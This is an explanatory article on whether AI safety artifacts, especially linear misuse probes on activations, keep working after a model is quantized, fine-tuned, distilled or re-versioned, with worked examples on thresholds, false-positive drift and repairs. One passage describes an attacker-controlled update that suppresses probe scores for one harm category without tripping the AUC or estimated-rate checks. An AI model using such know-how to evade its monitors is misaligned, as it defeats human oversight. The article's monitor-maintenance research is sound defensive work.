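# Which safety artifacts survive when a lab replaces its model with a successor

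## What changes when a model is replaced, and what safety work is attached to it

Companies that run large language models replace them often, sometimes within months. By then the developer has usually built up a stock of safety artifacts, which are tools, datasets, prompts and tests built to make a model safer or to check that it is safe, and kept for reuse. Some of these still work on the successor, the model that replaces the old one, but others keep producing numbers that no longer mean what they used to. The second case is more troublesome because nothing crashes, so nobody looks for a fault.

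Suppose a team maintains six safety tools for a chat assistant. A probe, which is a small classifier that runs on the model's internal numbers, flags requests for help with cyberattacks. A sparse autoencoder breaks those same numbers into features that people can label. A reward model scores answers during training, and a system prompt specifies what the assistant should refuse. A separate classifier screens the text going in and out, and a test suite measures how often the assistant gives dangerous help. When the lab replaces the model, the team has to decide which of the six to keep, which to repair and which to rebuild.

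Teams at Google and Reflection AI are in roughly this position. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the misuse probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with about 350,000 parameters that Reflection AI trained on its own model, Beam.

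### Kinds of replacement

"A new model" covers changes of very different sizes. From the smallest to the largest, roughly:

1. Quantization. The lab stores the same weights with fewer bits each, say 4 instead of 16, to save memory. This need not involve any training.
2. A light fine-tune, usually by LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The lab leaves the old weights alone and trains a small correction to add to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The lab can serve the correction as a separate adapter or merge it into the weights. In a variant, QLoRA, it trains the adapter on top of an already quantized model.
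3. New post-training on the same base. A base model is what comes out of pretraining, the long first run in which a network learns to predict text. Post-training is everything after that, from example conversations to reinforcement learning. A lab that returns to its base and redoes this stage gets a sibling of the old assistant, so two separate rounds of training lie between the model the artifacts came from and the model they now have to serve.
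4. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes the form now usual for small reasoning models: the developer fine-tunes an existing base on a very large set of reasoning traces that another model wrote.
5. A version increment, where the developer releases the next number in a series.
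6. A new pretraining run, which starts again from random weights, often with a different architecture and different data.

This ranks the changes by how much training they usually involve, and other measures give different orders. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) rates four-bit quantization as about as severe a change as distillation, based on the geometry of the weights alone.

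A version increment differs from the other entries because it is a product name, not a procedure. Llama 3.2-3B began as a pruned copy of Llama 3.1-8B (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Independence Tests for Language Models*), so it descends directly from the earlier model despite its new number. Qwen3 differs from Qwen2.5 in both architecture and pretraining corpus, according to Chen and colleagues. A team that reads only the version number would probably treat these two cases alike. Updates can also include smaller changes. Some of the public updates that Shire and Kim (2026) collected in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* raised the maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, and one enlarged the vocabulary.

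It is more useful to know which weights the successor started from. A lineage is the set of models that descend from one pretraining run. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) count fine-tuned, pruned, quantized and LoRA-merged models as relatives because they all inherit weights from a common ancestor. A student model trained from random weights to imitate a teacher is not related to that teacher, however closely their answers match. A distilled model therefore stays in the old lineage if it starts from the lab's old base model, and starts a new lineage if it is trained from random weights. Family names are a poor guide to lineage. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B share a recipe, but Chen and colleagues class them as "same-series" and reserve "shared-base" for models that come from one pretrained checkpoint.

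A lab knows the ancestry of its own models, but a company that builds on someone else's model may not know where that model came from. *modelDNA* (2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where the field that names a model's base is optional and unverified.

European regulators distinguish one model from the next in much the same way, but for a different purpose. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pretraining run and treat whatever the same provider develops from that run as the same model. A lab can therefore have five versions that count as one model under the guidelines but as separate models to whoever maintains the probes.

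Public research covers the six kinds of change unevenly. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) studies quantization and LoRA on models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Tsatsos covers distillation and instruction tuning on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim add updates from one released version to the next. All three studies use models with public weights, so they mostly leave out the largest commercial systems.

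### Activations and shared coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer takes the current list x, computes a correction F(x), and passes on the sum x + F(x). This running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it at one chosen layer.

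A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b, giving the score w·x + b. The score depends only on the activation's position along the direction w, so a change at right angles to w, however large, doesn't affect it.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, (3, 1) for a harmful prompt and (0, −2) for a benign one. The team's probe has weights (1, 0) and no offset, so it returns the first number, which is 3 for the harmful prompt and 0 for the benign one. With the alarm threshold set at 2, the probe flags only the harmful prompt.

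We can build a second model by rotating every activation a quarter turn anticlockwise and rotating the weights of every layer to match. The harmful prompt moves to (−1, 3) and the benign one to (2, 0). A neuron that used to read the stream with weights (1, 0) now reads it with (0, 1), and it still gets 3 from the harmful prompt. The second model gives the same answers as the first to every input. But the probe has not been rotated, so it now scores the harmful prompt at −1 and the benign one at 2. As a result, it misses the harmful prompt and flags the benign one.

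The same trick works in 4,096 dimensions. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the algebra for a rotation matrix Q, where QᵀQ is the identity. Each activation x becomes Qx, each matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_in Qᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it becomes Q W_out. The layer then computes W_in Qᵀ Q x, which equals W_in x, and its correction becomes Q F(x). The new sum is Qx + Q F(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the old sum rotated, as the next layer requires. *ARO* (2026) explains that the cancellation needs the same Q everywhere, from the first embedding to the output head. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) describes the result as "an identical function with completely different coordinates".

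A model ends up with one of these equivalent coordinate systems largely by chance, depending mainly on the random numbers it started from, so there is no reason to expect two separate pretraining runs to end up with the same one. A fine-tune, however, starts with every layer already using the same system. Training would have to change all the layers together to rotate that system, and doing so wouldn't improve the model's answers. We would therefore expect the harmful prompt to move only slightly, from (3, 1) to somewhere like (2.7, 1.4), and the old probe to score it at 2.7. Tsatsos calls this expectation the preserved-representation assumption. It might not hold after heavy post-training.

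The two-number picture also simplifies a little in other ways. Real residual streams do favour some axes over others. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each coordinate separately. This preference doesn't determine which concept lands on which axis, so it does little to help a probe from one training run work on another. Separately trained models can also differ by more than a rotation. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights cannot produce a score if the successor's activations have 5,120 entries. Some researchers try to estimate a mapping between two models and use it to transfer the tools, as McCann (2026) does for small transformers in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*.

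### Thresholds, false-positive rates and AUC

To act on a probe's scores, a team must choose a threshold and flag every prompt that scores at or above it. Suppose a probe gives five benign prompts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four harmful prompts the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9. A threshold of 6 flags one of the five benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%, and three of the four harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 75%. These two rates together are the operating point. Raising the threshold to 8 would remove the false positive but miss half of the harmful prompts.

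AUC is the area under a curve that plots the two rates against each other at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The harmful prompts at 8 and 9 score above all five benign ones, and those at 5 and 6 each score above four. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, for an AUC of 0.9. If a successor added 2 to every score, the AUC would stay at 0.9 because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but with the threshold unchanged, the false-positive rate would double to 40%.

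Deployed monitors need false-positive rates far below 20%. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, and Shire and Kim study a target of 1%. Even at 1%, a service with a million benign requests a day would flag 10,000 of them. A threshold that strict also depends on very few examples. With 1,000 stored benign prompts, it is about the tenth-highest score, which is determined by a handful of unusual prompts.

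Some systems have two thresholds. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe clears inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model, which is slower and costs more. Shifted scores would change the cascade's running cost as well as its error rates.

### What each artifact depends on

The artifacts differ in what they take from the old model, and this suggests a way to sort them.

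Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the old model's activations as input, and steering vectors modify those activations, so all three depend on that model's internal coordinates. An SAE is a learned dictionary. Its encoder picks out a few active features in an activation, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of those features' directions. People then label the features, for example as "mentions of weapons". A steering vector is a direction that the team adds to activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more readily.

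A reward model scores answers, and the lab uses those scores to train another model, called the policy. The reward model usually works on text, so a rotation of the policy's internal representations does not affect it. It does depend on the distribution of outputs, because it learned from the kinds of answers that earlier policies gave. A successor may give longer or cleverer answers, of a kind on which nobody has checked the reward model's scores. A classifier that screens outputs has a milder form of the same problem.

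A system prompt is text that the developer puts before every conversation. Any model can be given the same prompt, but its effect depends on how that model follows instructions, and engineers tend to choose the wording by testing it on their current model. The same is partly true of prompted classifiers. Kramár and colleagues define one as a pair, a prompt and a language model, so a lab that upgrades the language model has a new classifier even if it keeps the prompt.

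The remaining artifacts depend on little beyond text and human judgement. A classifier that screens users' requests takes no input from the assistant. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and the tasks are the same whichever model attempts them. Preference data (records of which of two answers people preferred) and rubrics (written marking criteria) also consist mostly of text and human judgement.

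Duan compares the two ends of this range, arguing that text-level guardrails are easier to reuse across models, while activation monitors are tied to the geometry of one checkpoint. Extending this argument to the artifacts in between gives a hypothesis about when each should fail. Artifacts that depend on a model's internal coordinates should mostly survive in successors built from the same pretraining run and fail when the successor is pretrained anew. Reward models should become less reliable as the successor's answers diverge from the old model's, whether or not the two share a pretraining run. System prompts should be sensitive to post-training, so they might fail on a sibling model where a probe still works. Text and human judgement should last longest.

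Hardly any artifact falls wholly into one group. A probe, for example, consists of a weight vector, a threshold and the labelled prompts that produced them, and only the prompts are independent of the model. The other artifacts are mixed in the same way.

| Artifact | Part most exposed to a new model | Part that is text or human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | weight vector, threshold | labelled prompts |
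| Sparse autoencoder | encoder, decoder, feature labels | text sample for training and labelling |
| Steering vector | direction, strength | contrasting prompts behind the direction |
| Reward model | learned scores | preference labels, rubric |
| System prompt | wording that suited the old model | the policy it expresses |
| Text classifier | examples of the old model's outputs | definition of harm, labelled requests |
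| Evaluation | recorded scores, prompting set-up | tasks, marking scheme |

The hypothesis comes from how people build these artifacts, and it could easily be wrong. If probes often stopped working after a light LoRA fine-tune, shared ancestry would guarantee much less than the two-number example suggests. Coordinates would matter less than the algebra implies if a direction carried over between separate pretraining runs without a mapping. An evaluation can also become useless with all its questions unchanged, because the successor answers them all correctly.

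## Checking a probe after the model is updated

If the coordinates hypothesis is right, a probe should still work after any update that starts from the old weights. This is easy to test because the team still has the probe and the labelled prompts used to build it, and only has to run those prompts through the successor. The test has four steps.

1. Freeze everything that turns an activation into an alarm: the weights w, the offset b, the layer, the threshold and the standardisation. Most probes don't take raw activations. They first subtract each coordinate's average over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation, and both numbers come from the old model. Recomputing them on the successor is already a repair, and would hide the change that the team wants to measure.
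2. Run the stored prompts through the successor and record its activations at the same layer and the same token positions.
3. Score labelled prompts that played no part in training the probe, and compute the AUC. Compare it with the old model's AUC on the same prompts.
4. Count how many benign prompts now score at or above the old threshold, and how many harmful ones do. These counts give the new operating point.

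Step 4 measures what users will experience, but step 3 is still worth doing because it helps to choose a repair. If the AUC is about the same but the rates have changed, a new threshold may be enough. If the AUC has fallen, the probe needs to be realigned or refitted (the next section covers both).

Sampling noise, changes to the prompt format and leaked test prompts can all distort the comparison. At a 1% target, 1,000 benign prompts should produce about 10 false positives, give or take 3, so a rise from 10 to 14 is weak evidence of damage. Shire and Kim therefore re-divided their benign prompts 1,000 times, averaged the results, and counted a probe as damaged only if its false-positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. An update can also change the chat template or default system prompt, which shifts the activations independently of the weights. Test prompts can also leak into the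 successor's training data. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model on a public set of 6,400 safety conversations, 810 of them contained one of their test prompts in a later turn. New hardware seems to matter much less. The same weights on two generations of GPU gave identical activations at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

### Quantization and light fine-tuning

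In June 2026 Duan published a large test of the AUC step on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had four probes, one each for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways: five kinds of quantization, three LoRA fine-tunes (on general instructions, on refusals, and on removing personal data), the same three LoRA adapters merged into the weights, and a QLoRA fine-tune on refusals.

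Duan measured every combination at six layers, with five copies of each probe trained on different subsamples. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. A cell counts as a big drop if its AUC fell by at least 0.05, and as a failure if its AUC ended below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
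| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization did almost no harm to the probes, even at four bits. One could not have predicted this from the weights alone, since Chen and colleagues rate four-bit quantization about as severe as distillation. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which mostly preserves the activations too, while fine-tuning is not. A team can probably keep its probes when it only quantizes the model, but it should still count false positives, because Duan did not measure them at a frozen threshold. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous study in which a frozen probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold fell after pruning, a different form of compression that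 deletes weights.

The LoRA result counts against the hypothesis, which treated a light fine-tune as an easy case. Merging the adapter made no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights, not the way the lab serves them. But the 2,520 cells provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. All the fine-tuning rows come from four adapters for each of two models, since merging an adapter doesn't create a new one, and neighbouring layers and resampled probes are far from independent. QLoRA may also look worse than it is, because its row contains only a refusal fine-tune, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

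The frequency of big drops depended heavily on the property that the probe detects. Across all twelve updates, big drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. These figures include the quantized models, which account for only 16 of the 768 big drops. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the personal-data probe must therefore have dropped in at least 82% of cells, and the refusal probe in at most 12%. Duan suggests that the presence of a phone number or an address is a narrow property, represented along directions that training easily displaces. Some of the fine-tunes also taught the models to handle personal data differently, but that can't fully explain the drops, because the refusal fine-tunes left the refusal probe nearly intact.

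The updated model mostly retained the information the probe had used. Duan trained a new probe on the updated model in each of 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The two classes were still separated along some direction, but the old probe's weight vector no longer matched it.

Duan also tried to predict how much an update would damage a probe before running the successor, using features such as the layer, the update type and the old probe's accuracy. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predicted and actual changes in AUC had a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model absent from the training data, the predictions were only slightly better than the table (0.67 against 0.64). A team with dozens of probes could use these predictions to decide which to check first, but would still need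 to check them all.

### Why rotation can leave the AUC unchanged

Distillation involves far more training than a LoRA fine-tune, so it might do more damage. Tsatsos tested this in October 2026 on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors: a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model, and the original developer's chat version. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?".

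Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. This direction differed by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. The frozen probes had an AUC between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest with the base models, and it changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 with the successors.

The geometry makes this less surprising. The quarter turn in the previous section ruined the probe because it moved the whole difference between harmful and benign prompts off the probe's axis, but a smaller turn moves only part of it. Suppose the average benign prompt is at (0, 0), the average harmful prompt is at (2, 0), individual prompts scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the probe's score is the first coordinate. If the successor turns everything by 30 degrees, the average harmful prompt moves to (1.73,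 1), and the gap along the probe's axis shrinks from 2 to 1.73, a factor of cos 30° = 0.87. For normally distributed scores, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

A turn of the same angle can also leave the probe working as well as before. Suppose the successor moves the average harmful prompt to (2, 1.15), so the first number doesn't change. The line from benign to harmful has again turned by 30 degrees, but the gap along the probe's axis is still 2. The classes now also differ in the second number, which the old probe doesn't use.

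The distilled models seem to show a mixture of the two. If the rotation had weakened the old probe as much as the cosine implies, it would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieves on the successor. It kept 88 to 98%. This comparison covers only four models, and the chat versions show no consistent pattern. The AUC also held up because the successors had more separation to lose. New probes trained on them were slightly more accurate than the old probes had been on the base models.

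Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and most of them turned by amounts similar to the safety direction. The angle between two models' safety directions is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe.

A high AUC doesn't show that a probe detects harm, because the probe may have learned which words tend to appear in harmful prompts. A keyword detector would survive an update just as well. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that only counts short runs of characters in the text. On XSTest, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. But on OR-Bench, whose benign prompts sound harmful, it scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama model's probe beat it by only 0.03.

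The probes also raised many false alarms on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38 to 68% on the distilled models. Their AUC on this test set changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction, so they still ranked prompts about as well as before, but the default threshold now produced more false alarms.

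### Rates at the old threshold

Suppose a probe's scores for benign prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If the scores for harmful prompts follow a bell curve with mean 3 and the same standard deviation, the probe catches 75% of them and has an AUC of 0.98.

If the update raises every score by 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new benign mean, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If the update lowers every score by 1 instead, the threshold is 3.33 standard deviations above the new benign mean. The probe flags about 1 benign prompt in 2,300 and catches only 37% of the harmful prompts. The AUC stays at 0.98 in both cases.

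Shire and Kim found both kinds of failure in November 2026. They studied 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests. In each test, they trained a probe for harmful prompts on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold to the successor. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058, and no probe was stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests, and in another it fell to about a twentieth of its original value.

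The largest rise in false positives, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model replaced the base version. The probe also caught more harmful prompts, 79% instead of 40%. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the chat model, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. These numbers are close to the downward shift in the example above. A team that checked only the AUC would have kept a probe that missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts.

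Nine of the ten rises happened when the old model was a base model. Among the eight updates that started from a model with some post-training, one rate doubled and one fell sharply. The later stages of post-training, such as training on preference data, barely moved the threshold. These results may mean that a probe trained on a chat model is safer to reuse, as an anonymous study of two other model families cited by Shire and Kim also suggests. They may also reflect the different prompt formats and mostly different datasets that Shire and Kim used for the two groups. Updates had less effect with a looser threshold. At a 5% target, 6 of the 18 cells moved by a factor of two, compared with 11 at the stricter target.

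Training can shift all of a probe's scores together because, although only a tiny fraction of the movement in activations is usually along the probe's direction, the total movement can be large. Shire and Kim gave the Mistral base model 25 steps of LoRA training on a public safety dataset. Measured in standard deviations, the average benign activation at one middle layer moved by 51 units, or about 0.8 for each of its 4,096 coordinates. The movement was within 3 degrees of a right angle to the probe's direction, but about 2 units of it still fell along that direction. Across layers, the false-positive rate missed its target by a factor of about ten. The same amount of training on general instructions moved the rate by a factor of about 1.6. The error was largest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact factors may not mean much.

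A shift is not quite the whole story, because updates also stretch or squeeze the scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both. It takes each benign prompt's old score x and predicts the new one as

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same quantities after it. If the spread in the example had also grown by a fifth, the false-positive rate would have reached 13% instead of 9%. The model reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, for which Shire and Kim had recorded their predictions in advance. Shifting the scores without stretching them managed 73%. Most of those cells hardly moved, however, and among the 22 that did, the two-moment model was right in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. It also needs the new scores of the same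 prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts, so it explains a change after the fact and does not forecast one.

Shire and Kim also describe a check that a team can run after an update with no labels beyond the stored benign prompts. The team scores these prompts on both models, treats each set of scores as a bell curve, and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

which is the estimated new false-positive rate divided by the estimated old one. In the example with the upward shift, G is about 0.092/0.010, or 9. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

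Shire and Kim tested this estimated-rate check on 156 combinations of update and layer, using separate prompts to measure the actual damage. It caught 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. An AUC check using Duan's cut-offs caught 2% of the damaged cases. A standard statistical test for any change in the distribution of scores caught 97%, but it also flagged nearly half of the undamaged cases.

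Counting the stored prompts above the threshold, which Shire and Kim recommend after every update, did about as well as the formula (94% caught and 89% cleared). With 1,000 or more benign prompts, there is little reason to use a more elaborate method. The formula is more useful with a small set. Only two of 200 prompts should exceed a 1% threshold, so the count depends on very few prompts, while the formula uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200.

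Both methods use only benign prompts, so neither can detect a loss confined to one type of harm. Shire and Kim showed this by playing an attacker who controls the update, training successors to give lower scores to a single category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they tried, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUC check or the estimated-rate check. Testing on a reserve of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, which the attacker had not seen, did reveal the loss. An ordinary update could presumably cause the same loss by accident, so it is worth reporting detection by category as well as overall.

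### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Duan found that small fine-tunes often ruin a probe's AUC, but Tsatsos and Shire and Kim found that much heavier training barely changes it. The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | quantization and LoRA-type tuning of chat models | base model to distilled or chat version | base to chat version, post-training stages, new versions |
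| Layer | six fixed depths, all counted | best layer on training prompts | best layer on the old model |
| Token position | last token of the prompt | average of the last 8 | average over the prompt |
| Regularisation (C) | not reported | 1 | 0.001 or 0.003 |
| Property | harm, high stakes, personal data, refusal | harm | harm |
| Main metric | AUC | AUC | rates at a frozen threshold |

Shire and Kim's conclusion sounds much gloomier than Tsatsos's because the two rest on different metrics. The AUC results in both studies agree, and Tsatsos's count of flagged benign prompts shows the same drift at a fixed threshold. Both studies do disagree with Duan about the AUC.

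The breadth of the property explains part of the conflict. Nearly half of Duan's big drops came from the personal-data probe, and nobody else tested one. Duan's refusal probe, which used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos, held up best. But the results for harmful requests still conflict. Duan used the WildGuardMix dataset, as did Shire and Kim, yet at least half of Duan's fine-tuned cells for that probe dropped by 0.05 or more, while none of Shire and Kim's did. Probes aren't always stable on XSTest either. Shire and Kim cite work by Bakker and Louizos on anchored probes (covered in a later section), in which ordinary probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUC on XSTest after small refusal fine-tunes.

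The choice of layer probably matters somewhat. A team would normally deploy a probe at its best layer, whereas Duan's percentages count every depth equally. The largest fall in AUC that Shire and Kim found at any layer was 0.106. But in eight of their ten cases, even the worst layer lost less than 0.05, so bad layers alone could hardly account for Duan's 43%.

Regularisation is the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small during training, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. A weakly penalised probe can put large weights on coordinates that happened to help with the training prompts, and those coordinates may be the first to drift. With C = 1 instead of their much smaller values, Shire and Kim's largest drop grew from 0.106 to 0.157. Tsatsos also used C = 1 and saw almost no drop, so a weak penalty isn't enough on its own to ruin a probe.

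Token position looks like the strongest candidate explanation. Averaging over a whole prompt should smooth out changes at individual tokens, but Duan's probes used only the last token. Shire and Kim repeated nine of their updates with a last-token probe, and the largest loss of AUC rose from about 0.004 to 0.048, just short of a big drop. The thresholds also behaved differently, with no false-positive rate doubling and three falling by more than half. This comparison isn't clean, because the last-token probes also had their own layers and values of C. Shire and Kim call the gap with Duan unexplained.

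Until someone varies these choices one at a time, it makes sense to treat the AUC after a fine-tune as unknown, particularly for a last-token probe or a narrow property. The threshold is suspect after any update that involves training, except perhaps the late stages of post-training. Reinforcement learning alone may be another exception. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained only with reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their base models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002.

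### Version increments and pretraining checkpoints

Several of Shire and Kim's updates were new versions of a released model: Llama 3 to 3.1, Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, and Mistral's 0.1 to 0.2. Shire and Kim don't say whether the developers continued training from the old weights or pretrained the new versions from scratch. If they pretrained any of them from scratch, a frozen probe would have worked across lineages, which would be an important result.

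There is some indirect evidence that the successors share an ancestor with the models they replaced. Shire and Kim report a similarity score of 0.993 out of 1 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at one layer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure (linear centred kernel alignment) ignores rotations, so two models with entirely different coordinates could score just as high. The probes are better evidence. If two models were pretrained separately, the old probe's weight vector should point in a more or less random direction in the new model, and its AUC there should be unpredictable. But the Qwen2 probe had an AUC of 0.975 on Qwen2.5, against 0.979 on Qwen2. The most likely explanation is that the two models share an ancestor, although the developers' records would be stronger evidence than this inference.

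Shire and Kim's selection criteria also favoured closely related models. Both models had to have the same number of parameters and the same activation width, which excluded the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Mistral's base models 0.2 and 0.3 have identical weights in every transformer layer and differ only in vocabulary size. The results therefore provide little evidence about new versions that were produced by a new pretraining run.

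Coordinates might also drift during a single pretraining run. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), Liu, Lun and colleagues trained probes on early checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and applied them to later ones. Their probes predict whether the model will solve a given task, not whether a prompt is harmful. On the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3, a probe from step 200,000 had an AUC of 0.764 on its own checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one, more than a million steps later. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the AUC of a probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by step 2,627,000.

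This suggests that a model's internal coordinates form fairly early and then stay stable. But the probe that carried over is a small transformer that takes input from every layer, so it may still work after changes that would break a probe made of a single weight vector. The linear probes in the same study had an average AUC of only 0.581 on the checkpoint they were trained on, so they had almost no predictive performance to transfer.

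The probe may also have learned how hard questions look, which does not change when the model does. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when they added random noise to a checkpoint's weights. The checkpoint's success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the rate predicted by the probe fell only from 52% to 46%. The probe's AUC fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76.

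## Repairing or refitting a probe

A team can usually save a probe that fails these checks, often without labelling anything new. The four main repairs, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

| Repair | What it changes | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | the threshold | stored benign prompts |
| Re-estimate the standardisation | each coordinate's average and standard deviation | the probe's training prompts, in their original mix |
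| Realign | adds a map from new activations to old ones | unlabelled prompts, run through both models |
| Refit | the whole probe | labelled prompts |

The evidence comes from Duan's updates of two small chat models and from Shire and Kim's public updates and fine-tunes. It therefore covers successors that share, or very probably share, a lineage with the old model.

### Re-setting the threshold

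The team runs its stored benign prompts through the successor and picks the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, an update lowered every score by 1, and the old threshold of 2.33 caught only 37% of harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores both original rates, 1% and 75%.

Shire and Kim tried this on nine tests in which the old model was a base model. With 1,000 stored prompts, the average false-positive rate was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target, and with fresh prompts from the same source it was 0.96 to 1.02 times the target. These are averages over many random divisions of the prompts, and a single re-set is less exact. For a team aiming for 1% with 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.31 percentage points, so the rate could easily end up at 0.7% or 1.3%. Ten thousand prompts would reduce the standard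 deviation to about 0.1 points.

Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the re-set, slightly below the 40% it caught on the old model. In most of the other tests, detection ended up close to its old level or above it.

The stored prompts also need to resemble what users send. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study in which resetting the threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The team must keep the prompts themselves, because it can't reset the threshold from the old scores alone.

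Some systems have several thresholds, like the two in the Gemini cascade. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, handles this for security detectors by recalibrating the whole range of scores. For each release, Berlin uses only benign samples to fit a curve that converts raw scores to false-positive rates. A given calibrated score then corresponds to the same false-positive rate in every release, so teams that use the detector can keep their thresholds.

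A new threshold can't help much if the probe no longer ranks prompts well. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, showed this with artificial scores. A new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy after a large shift of all the scores, but only 17 to 37% after the signal was weakened relative to the noise.

To tell these cases apart without labels, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones. If the points lie close to a rising line, the prompts are still in nearly the same order and a new threshold should be enough. Wide scatter means the order has changed.

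### Re-estimating the standardisation

The team can recompute each coordinate's average and standard deviation on the successor and keep the rest of the probe unchanged. New averages shift every score by the same amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. New standard deviations also change how much each coordinate counts, which can alter how the probe ranks inputs.

When Shire and Kim recomputed these numbers on the probe's original training prompts, half of them harmful and half benign, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. Resetting the threshold is more exact, so recomputing the numbers would mainly be useful if other software relies on the old threshold value.

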